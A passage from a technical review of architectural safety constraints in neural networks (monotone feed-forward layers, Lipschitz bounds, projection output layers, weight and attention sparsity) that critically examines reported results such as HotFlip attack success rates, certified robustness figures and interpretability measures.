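The reassuring half of the theory carries over less well to neural networks. The nearest equivalent of a NOT gate is a neuron that switches off when its weighted sum gets too high. Sung studies circuits of threshold gates, some of them negated in this way, and proves lower bounds on the number of negated gates. The bounds are exact for some functions, but they don't show that a trained transformer could manage with 10 negated neurons. Sung also shows that when an ordinary circuit uses as few NOT gates as possible, each must depend on the one before. A network with few layers has little room for such a chain. Fischer's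 NOT gates also work only because the rest of the circuit supplies exactly the inputs they need, so exempting 10 neurons at random would achieve nothing.

Fischer's doubling result shows that the monotone part needs to be at most twice as large if another part of the system supplies the opposites of the inputs. In a transformer, attention could supply them.

### Constraining only the feed-forward layers

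Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*. They argue that language models are easy to mislead partly because their feed-forward layers can cancel or reverse features when nothing in the text calls for it. They therefore make those layers monotone and leave attention unconstrained to handle negation and contrast. They test this on T5-small, a model that turns one text into another, such as a summary. It has about 60 million parameters, of which about 24 million are in the feed-forward layers.

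They replace each feed-forward update with

F(h) = h + A†g(Ah)

Here h is the list of 512 numbers that represents a token at that point in the network. The fixed matrix A has p rows, each standing for a direction with a meaning, such as how severe a described danger is. Multiplying h by A gives p scores. The function g is a small feed-forward network that turns these into p adjustments, and the fixed matrix A† translates the adjustments back into changes to h. Because AA† is the identity matrix, multiplying the result by A gives

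AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah)

The update adds g(old scores) to the old scores. If g is monotone, a token with higher scores than another before the update has scores at least as high as the other's afterward. To keep g monotone, Cooper and colleagues compute each of its weights as log(1 + e^v), which is positive for any v, and train v without constraints.

The paper acknowledges that constraining these updates does not make the whole model monotone. Attention and normalisation come between the constrained updates and can reverse the order they preserve, so adding a safety instruction to a prompt could still make the output less safe.

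They fine-tuned the altered model on about 150,000 examples, mostly for summarisation, and compared it with an unaltered T5-small fine-tuned in the same way. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between a model's summary and one written by a person. The HotFlip attack replaces up to five words of the input to raise the model's loss.

| | Original T5-small | Fine-tuned baseline | Monotone feed-forward layers |
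|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | not reported | 2.21 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail news | 26.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L, XSUM news | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| HotFlip success | 69% | 63% | 19% |
| Average rise in loss under HotFlip | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Cooper and colleagues call the loss of performance modest, and in ROUGE-L it is about 3%. But validation loss is 15% higher, and the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls from about 11% to 8%. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a smaller rise in loss was equivalent to losing most of the training compute. That figure does not transfer to T5-small, but it is a reason to distrust overlap scores such as ROUGE-L. The original T5-small also beats both fine-tuned models on CNN/DailyMail, so the baseline is not a demanding standard on that test.

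### Whether monotonicity explains the robustness

The drop in successful attacks is too large to be due to sampling chance. Even with only 100 test examples, the margins of error, about 12% to 28% for the monotone model and 53% to 72% for the baseline, do not overlap. (The abstract's drop from 69% to 19% compares the monotone model with the one that had no fine-tuning.) An attack counts as a success if it makes the result more than 10% worse. Cooper and colleagues define this once by ROUGE-L and once by loss, and their averages fit the loss definition. That definition slightly favours the monotone model, because its loss starts higher and so has to rise by about 0.27 instead of 0.22. But its loss also rises 60% less in absolute terms, so the definition accounts for little of the difference.

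A more serious limitation is that the reported results come from one training run of each kind. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results, but on the same trained models, so the repetition doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. T5-small is also tiny by current standards. And although the paper refers to jailbreaks, the experiments measure how well the models summarise under attack, not whether anyone can get them to do something harmful.

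Two missing comparisons matter most. The first is with a fully monotone model. Without it, the experiment cannot show that the targeted constraint reduces performance less than a uniform one. Such a model would be hard to build because non-negative weights do not make attention monotone. Attention divides a fixed total of 100% among positions, so a higher share for one token means lower shares for others, and the output can fall when an input rises. The nested-set argument shows that full monotonicity could not allow a lower training loss than the targeted constraint, but it does not show how much higher the loss would be.

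The second missing comparison is a model with the same matrices A and A† in which the weights of g can have any sign. This comparison is needed because the new update differs from the old one in more than the signs of its weights. It uses only p scores and can write only in p directions, and Cooper and colleagues do not report p. If p is much smaller than 512, the new layers are far less powerful than the old ones, which could by itself explain both the higher loss and the weaker response to changed words. The new layers also start training with g close to zero, which in effect discards what the original feed-forward layers had learned. The conclusion that the experiment isolates monotonicity as the cause is therefore too strong.

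HotFlip uses gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a small change in each word. It picks the five positions where the gradient is largest, then chooses the new words the same way. Cooper and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that some neurons in a monotone layer reach a flat part of their activation function and stay there as their inputs rise, which weakens the gradients. If they are right, harmful substitutions could be just as common as before and only harder for HotFlip to find.

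The argument also needs an activation that flattens out for large inputs, and ReLU does not. When every neuron in g is on a flat part of its activation, g is constant and the layer adds the same vector to every token. Such a network would resist attacks in the same way as one with its feed-forward layers switched off.

The only test without gradients is inconclusive because the attack barely worked on either model. Cooper and colleagues searched for short sequences of words that would raise the loss when placed before any input. These raised it by 0.73% in the monotone model and 0.89% in the baseline. A better test would find harmful substitutions on the baseline and try them on the monotone model, or search for them by trial and error. Either would take little compute on a model this small.

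### One attention head or all of them

An older experiment compared a narrow and a broad version directly, though it used a different kind of monotonicity and measured accuracy rather than safety. In some tasks, such as converting spelling to pronunciation, the output follows the order of the input. *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity* (Rios, Amrhein and colleagues, 2021) therefore encouraged attention to move steadily forward through the input. It added a penalty to the training loss whenever the average position a head attended to moved backwards from one output step to the next. This penalty influences the flow of information but is not a strict architectural constraint. It was applied either to every attention head or to one head in each layer, and the results are averages of three runs.

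| Task and measure | No penalty | All heads | One head per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling to pronunciation, word errors (lower is better) | 27.79 ± 0.24 | 27.99 ± 0.60 | 27.70 ± 0.37 |
| Word inflection, 10,000 examples, edit distance (lower is better) | 0.097 ± 0.001 | 0.099 ± 0.002 | 0.098 ± 0.000 |
| Word inflection, 1,000 examples, accuracy | 81.33 ± 0.02 | 81.02 ± 0.17 | 81.67 ± 0.13 |
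| Conversion between scripts, character score | 89.63 ± 0.04 | 89.47 ± 0.08 | 89.61 ± 0.06 |
| Swiss German to standard German, BLEU score | 32.83 ± 0.20 | 32.17 ± 0.78 | 31.55 ± 0.71 |

The targeted version did better than the uniform one on four of the five tasks, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for inflection with 1,000 examples, where the penalty on one head also improved on no penalty. Rios and colleagues suspect that a penalty on every head pushes them all towards the same position, so the model loses the variety that makes several heads useful. In Swiss German, where the targeted version did worst, word order sometimes changes in translation. In one sentence, the second word of the output depended on a verb near the end of the input, and with the penalty on all heads, attention moved along the sentence in order and missed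 the verb.

The strength of the penalty mattered as well as the number of heads it applied to. On the Swiss German task with all heads penalised, Rios and colleagues could reduce backward movement of attention by a factor of 10 to 20 with no loss of quality, but a heavier penalty made the translations much worse. In the inflection task, the models at first avoided backward movement by attending to the same position at every step, so Rios and colleagues had to change the penalty to require some forward movement.

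The two versions also had different effects. Penalizing one head per layer left the other heads about as free to move backwards as before. In the pronunciation task they became slightly less monotonic, with their share of steps without backward movement falling from 77.0% to 75.1%. This hardly matters when the aim is accuracy, but the one-head penalty would have failed if the aim had been to stop attention from moving backwards at all.

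## Guarantees on sensitivity and on outputs

A monotone network guarantees the direction in which its output moves. A Lipschitz bound limits how far it moves. A network f has a Lipschitz bound of L if, for any two inputs x and y,

size of (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ L × size of (x − y)

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant, the most by which the network can magnify a small change in its input.

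Such a bound matters for safety because attackers can make many image classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Anyone who knows L can calculate a distance within which no change can alter the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, give the formula for ordinary (Euclidean) distance:

safe distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

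If the top two scores are 5 and 3 and L is 1, the safe distance is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If L is 1,000, the safe distance is only 0.0014, so a large lead guarantees little unless L is small. In one example from the tutorial, an ordinary classifier led by 10.2 points on a photograph, but lost the whole lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network with an L of 1 led by only about 0.34 on the same photograph, but its safe distance was 0.24.

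### Why every layer counts

The bounds of successive layers multiply, so 24 layers that each magnify a change by at most 1.5 have a combined bound of 1.5^24, or about 17,000. To keep the combined bound at 10, each layer would need a bound of about 1.10.

If 23 layers have a bound of 1 and the last has a bound of 1,000, the bound for the whole network is 1,000. This is the clearest case for a uniform constraint. Dividing all the final scores by 1,000 does not help, because it shrinks L and the lead by the same factor and leaves the safe distance unchanged.

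Transformers make the problem harder in two ways. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so even a block with a bound of 1 can double a change, and 24 of them can magnify it almost 17 million times. Attention is worse because it computes relevance scores by multiplying one part of the input by another, so, like x², it gets steeper without limit as the input grows. Softmax, the step that turns the scores into shares, is harmless by comparison, with a bound of only 1/2 according to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025). Attention does have a bound if the vectors entering it are limited in size, but *How Smooth Is Attention?* finds that this bound grows with the square root of the length of the text.

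### A transformer with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained every part of a transformer at once. Throughout training, they capped each matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. After each training step, they either scaled down the whole matrix or reduced only the singular values that were too large. They used the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum size, so they could calculate how much shrinking would cancel each step's growth.

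They also changed the architecture, replacing the usual sum in the residual stream with a weighted average so that a block with a bound of 1 can no longer double differences in its input. They scaled down the attention scores, limited the size of the embeddings and removed the normalisation layers, which can greatly magnify small differences. The models had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

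| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

The model with the useful bound is much worse, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much text, and its bound is useless as a guarantee because the safe distance would be far below any computer's rounding error. The bound can jump from 10 to 10^264 because the magnification in each layer multiplies through the depth of the network. Two matrices with a cap of 16 can together magnify a change about 227 times within one MLP layer,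 after a small reduction from a rescaled activation function.

Even a bound of 10 is a weaker guarantee for text than for images. The embeddings in these models have a size of at most 1, so swapping one word for another can move a vector by up to 2 and the output scores by up to 20, which is more than enough to replace one confident prediction with another. Brau and colleagues describe an approach by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that suits language better because it measures the safe distance by the number of text edits.

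On easier problems, the constraint did little or no harm to performance. A transformer of about 2 million parameters with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, against 1.47 for a published baseline that Newhouse and colleagues suspect was poorly tuned. They also trained two small image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, with bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619. The one with the lower bound stayed more accurate as attacks grew stronger. However, the two used different optimisers and different constraints, and 45% is a low score on that test.

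### Loose bounds and tight ones

A provable bound can be far above a network's actual sensitivity. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which may be far from true in a deep network. Calculating the exact constant is computationally hard, so researchers usually use the product or a slightly tighter bound.

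The activations in the table suggest that 10^264 is a gross overestimate. The largest activation in that model was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's largest. This evidence is indirect because it shows how large the activations were on one batch of ordinary text, not how they respond to an attack. The experiment is consistent with a true sensitivity of 5 or of 5 million.

The best later results use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product bound is nearly tight. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers this way with up to 2 billion parameters and a bound of 1 for the whole network. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest model classified 57.0% correctly. For 41.2% it was both correct and provably safe against changes of up to 36/255, about 0.14. For a version trained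 for a distance of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. Unconstrained networks exceed 80% on ordinary accuracy, so the loss is still large, but it shrinks as the models grow. In tests with 400 of the classes, making the network four times wider raised the provably safe share from 22.9% to 30.0%.

LipNeXt has no attention. It moves information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of the numbers sideways, which cannot magnify anything. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several attempts to certify vision transformers, but Brau and colleagues know of none that comes near the safe distances of convolutional networks. Guarantees for language models are weaker still. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for certifying parts of transformers, assumes a bound of 1 for every block because it cannot prove that bound for real models.

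Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb proved in 2026 that transformers with a modified form of attention can approximate any function that has a sensitivity bound of 1 and outputs a single number, so the difficulty does not seem to be that such transformers can express too little. But predicting language may require a function of a different kind. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse what should come next, and a network that cannot react sharply to a small change will handle this badly.

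A guarantee also depends on the program that calculates it. A common method of estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the safe distance too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier labeled a model safe on 98.42% of test images at a distance where attacks succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

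### Sensitivity without constrained layers

Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes. A final layer that processes only one input at a time can't compare the outputs for different inputs, so it can't enforce a useful limit on sensitivity. Randomised smoothing provides a limit by running the same network many times on copies of the input with random noise added, and returning the most frequent answer. Two similar inputs produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the share of runs that return each answer can't differ much between them, however erratic the network is.

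If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives one class 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the safe distance is about 0.64. No layer needs a constraint. However, every answer takes many runs, and the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the votes are a sample. The network also has to classify noisy inputs well enough to produce a clear majority. The earlier conclusion that a sensitivity guarantee needs constraints on every layer therefore applies to guarantees that come from the architecture. A developer who can accept the extra running time may be able to leave the weights unconstrained.

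### Constraining only the final layer

Many safety requirements concern a single output and need no comparison. Suppose a network sets the speed of a car, and the allowed range is 0 to 100. The body of the network, which has no constraints, proposes a speed v. A final layer then returns the nearest allowed speed:

output = min(max(v, 0), 100)

A proposal of 80 passes through unchanged, and a proposal of 130 becomes 100. This is a projection onto the allowed set. The body cannot make the car exceed the limit, because every output must pass through the final layer. The limit can also depend on the input, falling to 60 when a sensor detects a wet road.

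With the projection, the network can still approximate any permitted behaviour. If the right speed is 95 and the body proposes 103, the final layer returns 100, which is closer. Clipping never increases the error when the correct answer is allowed. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for outputs y that must satisfy A(x)y ≤ b(x), a list of linear inequalities that may change with the input x. If the body can approximate any continuous function, the whole network can approximate any continuous function that obeys the inequalities. A second theorem guarantees that every output obeys them, as long as they vary continuously with the input and never contradict one another.

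With several outputs and several limits, finding an allowed point takes more work. For each combination of limits, CAffNet computes a candidate

f − A⁺(Af − b) + (I − A⁺A)w

where f is the body's proposal, A and b describe the chosen limits, A⁺ is a kind of inverse of A, and I is the identity matrix. In the speed example A is 1, b is 100 and f is 130, so the candidate is 130 − (130 − 100) = 100 and the last term vanishes. If the network also controls the steering, which the speed limit leaves free, the last term adds a learned correction w to the steering whenever the layer cuts the speed. CAffNet discards candidates that break any of the other limits and returns the one closest to the proposal.

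Zhao and colleagues compared CAffNet with a network that had only a penalty for violations in its training loss. Lower scores are better, and the times are for the whole test set.

| Task | Score, penalty only | Score, CAffNet | Time, penalty only | Time, CAffNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve between limits | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 2.9 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Solving optimisation problems | −0.176 | −0.343 | 1.2 ms | 1,298 ms |
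| Driving a robot around obstacles | 438,000 | 862,000 | 43 ms | 1,563 ms |

CAffNet broke no limits in any of the three tasks, while the unconstrained network broke some in all of them. CAffNet's advantage in the first task was smaller than the variation between runs. In the second, it came close to a conventional solver's result of −0.349 and was about 20 times faster than the solver, but roughly 1,100 times slower than the unconstrained network. In the third, the robot's score, which counts distance from the goal and control effort, was about twice as bad with CAffNet's guarantee. But the unconstrained network drove the robot into obstacles, so its better score is not a fair standard.

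The running time depends mainly on the number of combinations. With 10 limits and 5 outputs, there are 637 candidates. A lighter version keeps only the single limits and the largest combinations, which leaves 262. In the optimisation task, this version cut the running time by about 45% with no loss of quality. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can approximate whatever the full version can.

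Adding the final layer only after training can make a controller fail. When Zhao and colleagues added the same projection to a robot controller trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. A constraint applied at one layer can therefore affect how the rest of the network needs to be trained.

### Obstacles on both sides

Linear inequalities can only describe an allowed set without gaps, which is often too simple. For example, a car facing an obstacle might be allowed to steer left, between −30 and −10 degrees, or right, between 10 and 30 degrees, but not straight on. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles such cases by training a second network to estimate which piece of the allowed set is nearest, then projecting the proposed output onto that piece. If the body proposes 4 degrees, the output should be 10. A poor estimate might produce −10 instead,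 which is worse but still allowed, so the guarantee does not depend on the second network's accuracy.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a simulated object that moves along a line and has to stay within safe combinations of position and speed. The controller had to imitate a policy that was sometimes unsafe. A network with plain training copied the policy almost perfectly, with an error of 0.000008, but violated the safety constraints. Repairing that network afterwards made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and ended with an error of 0.3. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no safe controller can copy an unsafe policy exactly. Chung and Kousik prove that ShardNet's outputs stay in the allowed set, but they don't prove universal approximation, and they have tested the method only on problems with very few dimensions.

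The gap in the allowed set also conflicts with guarantees on sensitivity. If the proposal moves from −0.1 to 0.1 degrees, the output jumps from −10 to 10. A network with this final layer can't have a Lipschitz bound, however tightly the earlier layers are constrained. Projection onto a fixed convex set avoids this problem because it never moves two points further apart.

### What a formula can express

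These final layers leave the body of the network unconstrained and don't require a search for the components responsible for a behaviour, but someone has to write the safety property as a formula over inputs and outputs.

Such formulas can also enforce requirements about the whole future, such as "never hit the wall", because a barrier function turns them into limits on the present output. For example, if the rule limits a robot's approach speed in metres per second to half its distance from the wall in metres, the robot can travel at 5 when it is 10 metres away and at 1 when it is 2 metres away, so it slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall. In their second paper, Zhao and colleagues let the network learn how strict this rule should be in different places, while still requiring the approach speed to be zero at the wall. Their controller had no violations and an average cost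 of 226, compared with 379 for a well-tuned conventional safety filter and 1,095 for a badly tuned one.

The formula also has to be right. Chung and Kousik ran ShardNet with safe sets that another network had learned. All 3,000 simulated runs stayed safe when they had verified the set, but about 20 of 3,000 broke the safety rules when they had not, even though the final layer worked as designed. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantee covers only hazards for which someone has specified limits.

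Nobody knows how to write the list for honesty in prose. Whether a sentence is honest depends on what the speaker believes and on what the listener will take it to mean, and neither is a linear function of the scores for the next token. A developer can set the probability of certain words to zero, and this is a valid constraint on outputs, as certain as the speed limit. But the model can still express the same falsehood in other words, a kind of rerouting that a constraint on the final layer prevents in a car.

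The studies of sensitivity and of outputs concern guarantees of different properties on different tasks, so they can only be compared indirectly. They show that enforcing a speed limit doesn't require constraining every layer, but they don't show that a final layer provides the same protection as a Lipschitz bound with less loss of performance.

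## Sparse weights throughout or sparse attention alone

If nobody can write a safety property as a formula, people may have to inspect the network to work out what it computes. This is hard because each neuron in a language model reads from and writes to hundreds or thousands of channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. A sparsity constraint removes most of these connections. Researchers have tried it on every weight matrix, on attention alone and on the feed-forward neurons alone.

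### Why fewer connections should help

A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each concept uses a combination of neurons and each neuron is used by several concepts. Suppose a network has four neurons and each concept sets two of them to 1. Four neurons form six pairs, so the network can represent six concepts. A later neuron detects a concept by adding up its two neurons and activating if the sum exceeds 1.5. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If one concept uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, a text that contains both sets all four to 1, and the network detects all six concepts at once.

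Superposition saves neurons but makes them hard to interpret. In the example, each neuron takes part in three concepts, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is present. Superposition also uses more connections. Each of the six concepts needs two connections in and two out, or 24 in total, while giving each concept its own neuron would take only 12. Superposition therefore works best when neurons are scarce and connections are plentiful, so making a network wider and sparser should reduce it.

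A related problem in dense networks is that it can be unclear which weights are useful and which add noise that the model tolerates. This remained unclear even after researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread split a small transformer's prediction into the contributions of separate paths. A weight of exactly zero avoids this ambiguity because it contributes nothing to the prediction.

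### Keeping 1 weight in 1,000

Gao and colleagues start training with all the weights and gradually lower the number that may be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. They also zero all but the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model.

Even this constraint, the clearest example of a uniform one, is slightly targeted, because it exempts one dense table that adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to the current token. People can easily understand the table. It lowers the loss, and the sparse weights no longer have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

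To find the circuit for one of their 20 Python tasks, Gao and colleagues attach a switch to every node, meaning each neuron, attention channel and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then train the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.

The circuit for closing strings works in two steps. First, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows where the string began, while the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Then a later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

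Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. But this circuit is much more entangled than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without examples of the task.

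The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing models with equal pretraining loss. In a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss, because the same number of connections can be placed in more possible positions. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text did not solve this problem, because it generally made the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss.

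### Where the extra compute goes

Part of the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The matrix units need solid blocks of numbers, and irregularly scattered zeros break up the blocks. A program that skips the zeros has to use the rest of the chip, which is about 16 times slower. Skipping should therefore save time only if fewer than about 1 weight in 16 is nonzero, and Gao and colleagues found that the threshold in practice was about 1 in 100.

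With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, skipping zeros could make multiplying by a weight matrix at most about 60 times faster than if the matrix were dense. But a training step needs three multiplications of similar size for each weight matrix, to compute the layer's output, pass the error back to earlier layers and work out how to change the weights. The last multiplies two dense matrices, although most of the result goes unused, so unless someone finds a way to approximate it, skipping zeros can make training at most about three times faster. Gao and colleagues did not rebuild their training software to skip zeros, so most of the computation in training their models was multiplication by zero.

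The rest of the penalty comes from expressive power and imperfect training. With fewer connections, a network of a given size can represent fewer functions, and many neurons in the sparse models stop activating on any input. Gao and colleagues do not divide the penalty between these causes, but hardware could explain much of it. Suppose a model with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero takes 1,000 times the compute of an equally good dense model, counting the multiplications by zero. It then does about as many useful multiplications as the dense model, so the hardware explains nearly the whole penalty. If instead 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, the sparse model does ten times as many useful multiplications, so it would be less efficient even on hardware that skipped the zeros.

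Better chips would not remove the penalty completely, because handling scattered weights takes extra space for wiring. A targeted constraint would confine the penalty to the sparse layers, but the total could still be high. If one layer in eight cost 100 times as much to run as before, the whole model would cost about 13 times as much (7/8 + 100/8).

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

A small circuit is misleading if the full model gets its answer in some other way. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue text such as "when Leo ran," with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over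 95% accuracy on this task, while choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person named. Drori used only sentences with one man and one woman to search for circuits, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits almost always got those sentences wrong.

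Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Unlike the original, Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues found that deleting their circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, which is some evidence that the full models rely on those circuits. They also acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test, which requires that the activity of irrelevant nodes can be replaced with any value it takes on ordinary text.

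Other evidence does not depend on finding circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off single weights in the MLP layers and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the rule also worked on new text. In one of Drori's sparse models, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to interpret, although most nonzero weights still have no simple explanation.

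Drori's sparse model also has a dense output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this combination retains more capability for its sparsity than making the whole model sparse. That favours a targeted constraint, but they were commenting on earlier work and did not test the claim in their own experiment.

### Thinning only the attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with trained models and remove only the attention connections between tokens. The weights stay dense. In ordinary attention, every available position gets at least a small share, so some information flows along every connection. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each connection, which opens with probability

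σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors that the head already uses to judge how relevant position j is to position i, and σ turns any number into a probability. Nothing passes through a closed gate. Training then solves this problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

It does so by minimising

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. While the loss is above the limit τ, λ rises and training puts more weight on prediction. When the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training closes more gates. The researchers thus fix the cost in advance and let training find how much sparsity it buys.

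| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. A passage of 64 tokens has 4,096 pairs of positions, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves an average GPT-2 head with at most nine connections for the whole passage. In a preliminary test with much longer texts, a model that kept about 0.4% of its connections found hidden facts 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for its dense counterpart.

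OLMo largely kept its benchmark scores, and Draye and colleagues describe performance as unharmed, but benchmark scores can miss a decline in ability. A 0.04 rise in loss may be equivalent to training with substantially less compute.

Draye and colleagues compared circuits using activation patching, which replaces a component's activity to see how the answer changes. They counted the components needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the constraint had already removed over 99% of the connections that a circuit could have included.

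These circuits do not explain the original models. Only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the dense one, so the constraint had partly reorganised the computation. The feed-forward layers stay dense, so superposition in their neurons also remains possible. If some computation moved from attention into those layers, a count of heads and attention connections would not include it.

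### Constraining only the feed-forward neurons

An earlier attempt to constrain the feed-forward neurons shows how an unwanted computation can survive. Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, in 2022. It replaces the activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

where u is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns the list into shares, as it does in attention. If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 1, their shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and their outputs are 3.64, 0.045 and 0.045. The strongest neuron's lead grows from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1. This competition encourages neurons to specialise, and more of them did respond to a single concept.

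But Barez and colleagues explain that the weaker neurons still carried many mixed concepts, which a later normalisation layer could amplify. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, so 0.003, −0.001 and −0.002 come out the same as 3, −1 and −2. Much of the superposition that SoLU suppressed could therefore return. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

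A stricter constraint on the same neurons can block this route. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer pass on a signal. The others are exactly zero, so rescaling leaves them at zero. This suggests that SoLU's constraint leaked mainly because it was soft, not because it covered only part of the network.

Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer models on children's stories. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which other passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Random guessing would give 50%. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather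 than width.

The price was a much wider network. To match the dense model's loss, the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons in each MLP layer. However, making the constraint stricter became only moderately more expensive. Over the range that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. But they measured the interpretability only of feed-forward neurons, so concepts could still be mixed together in the attention heads, which had no such constraint.

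### Why the costs are hard to compare

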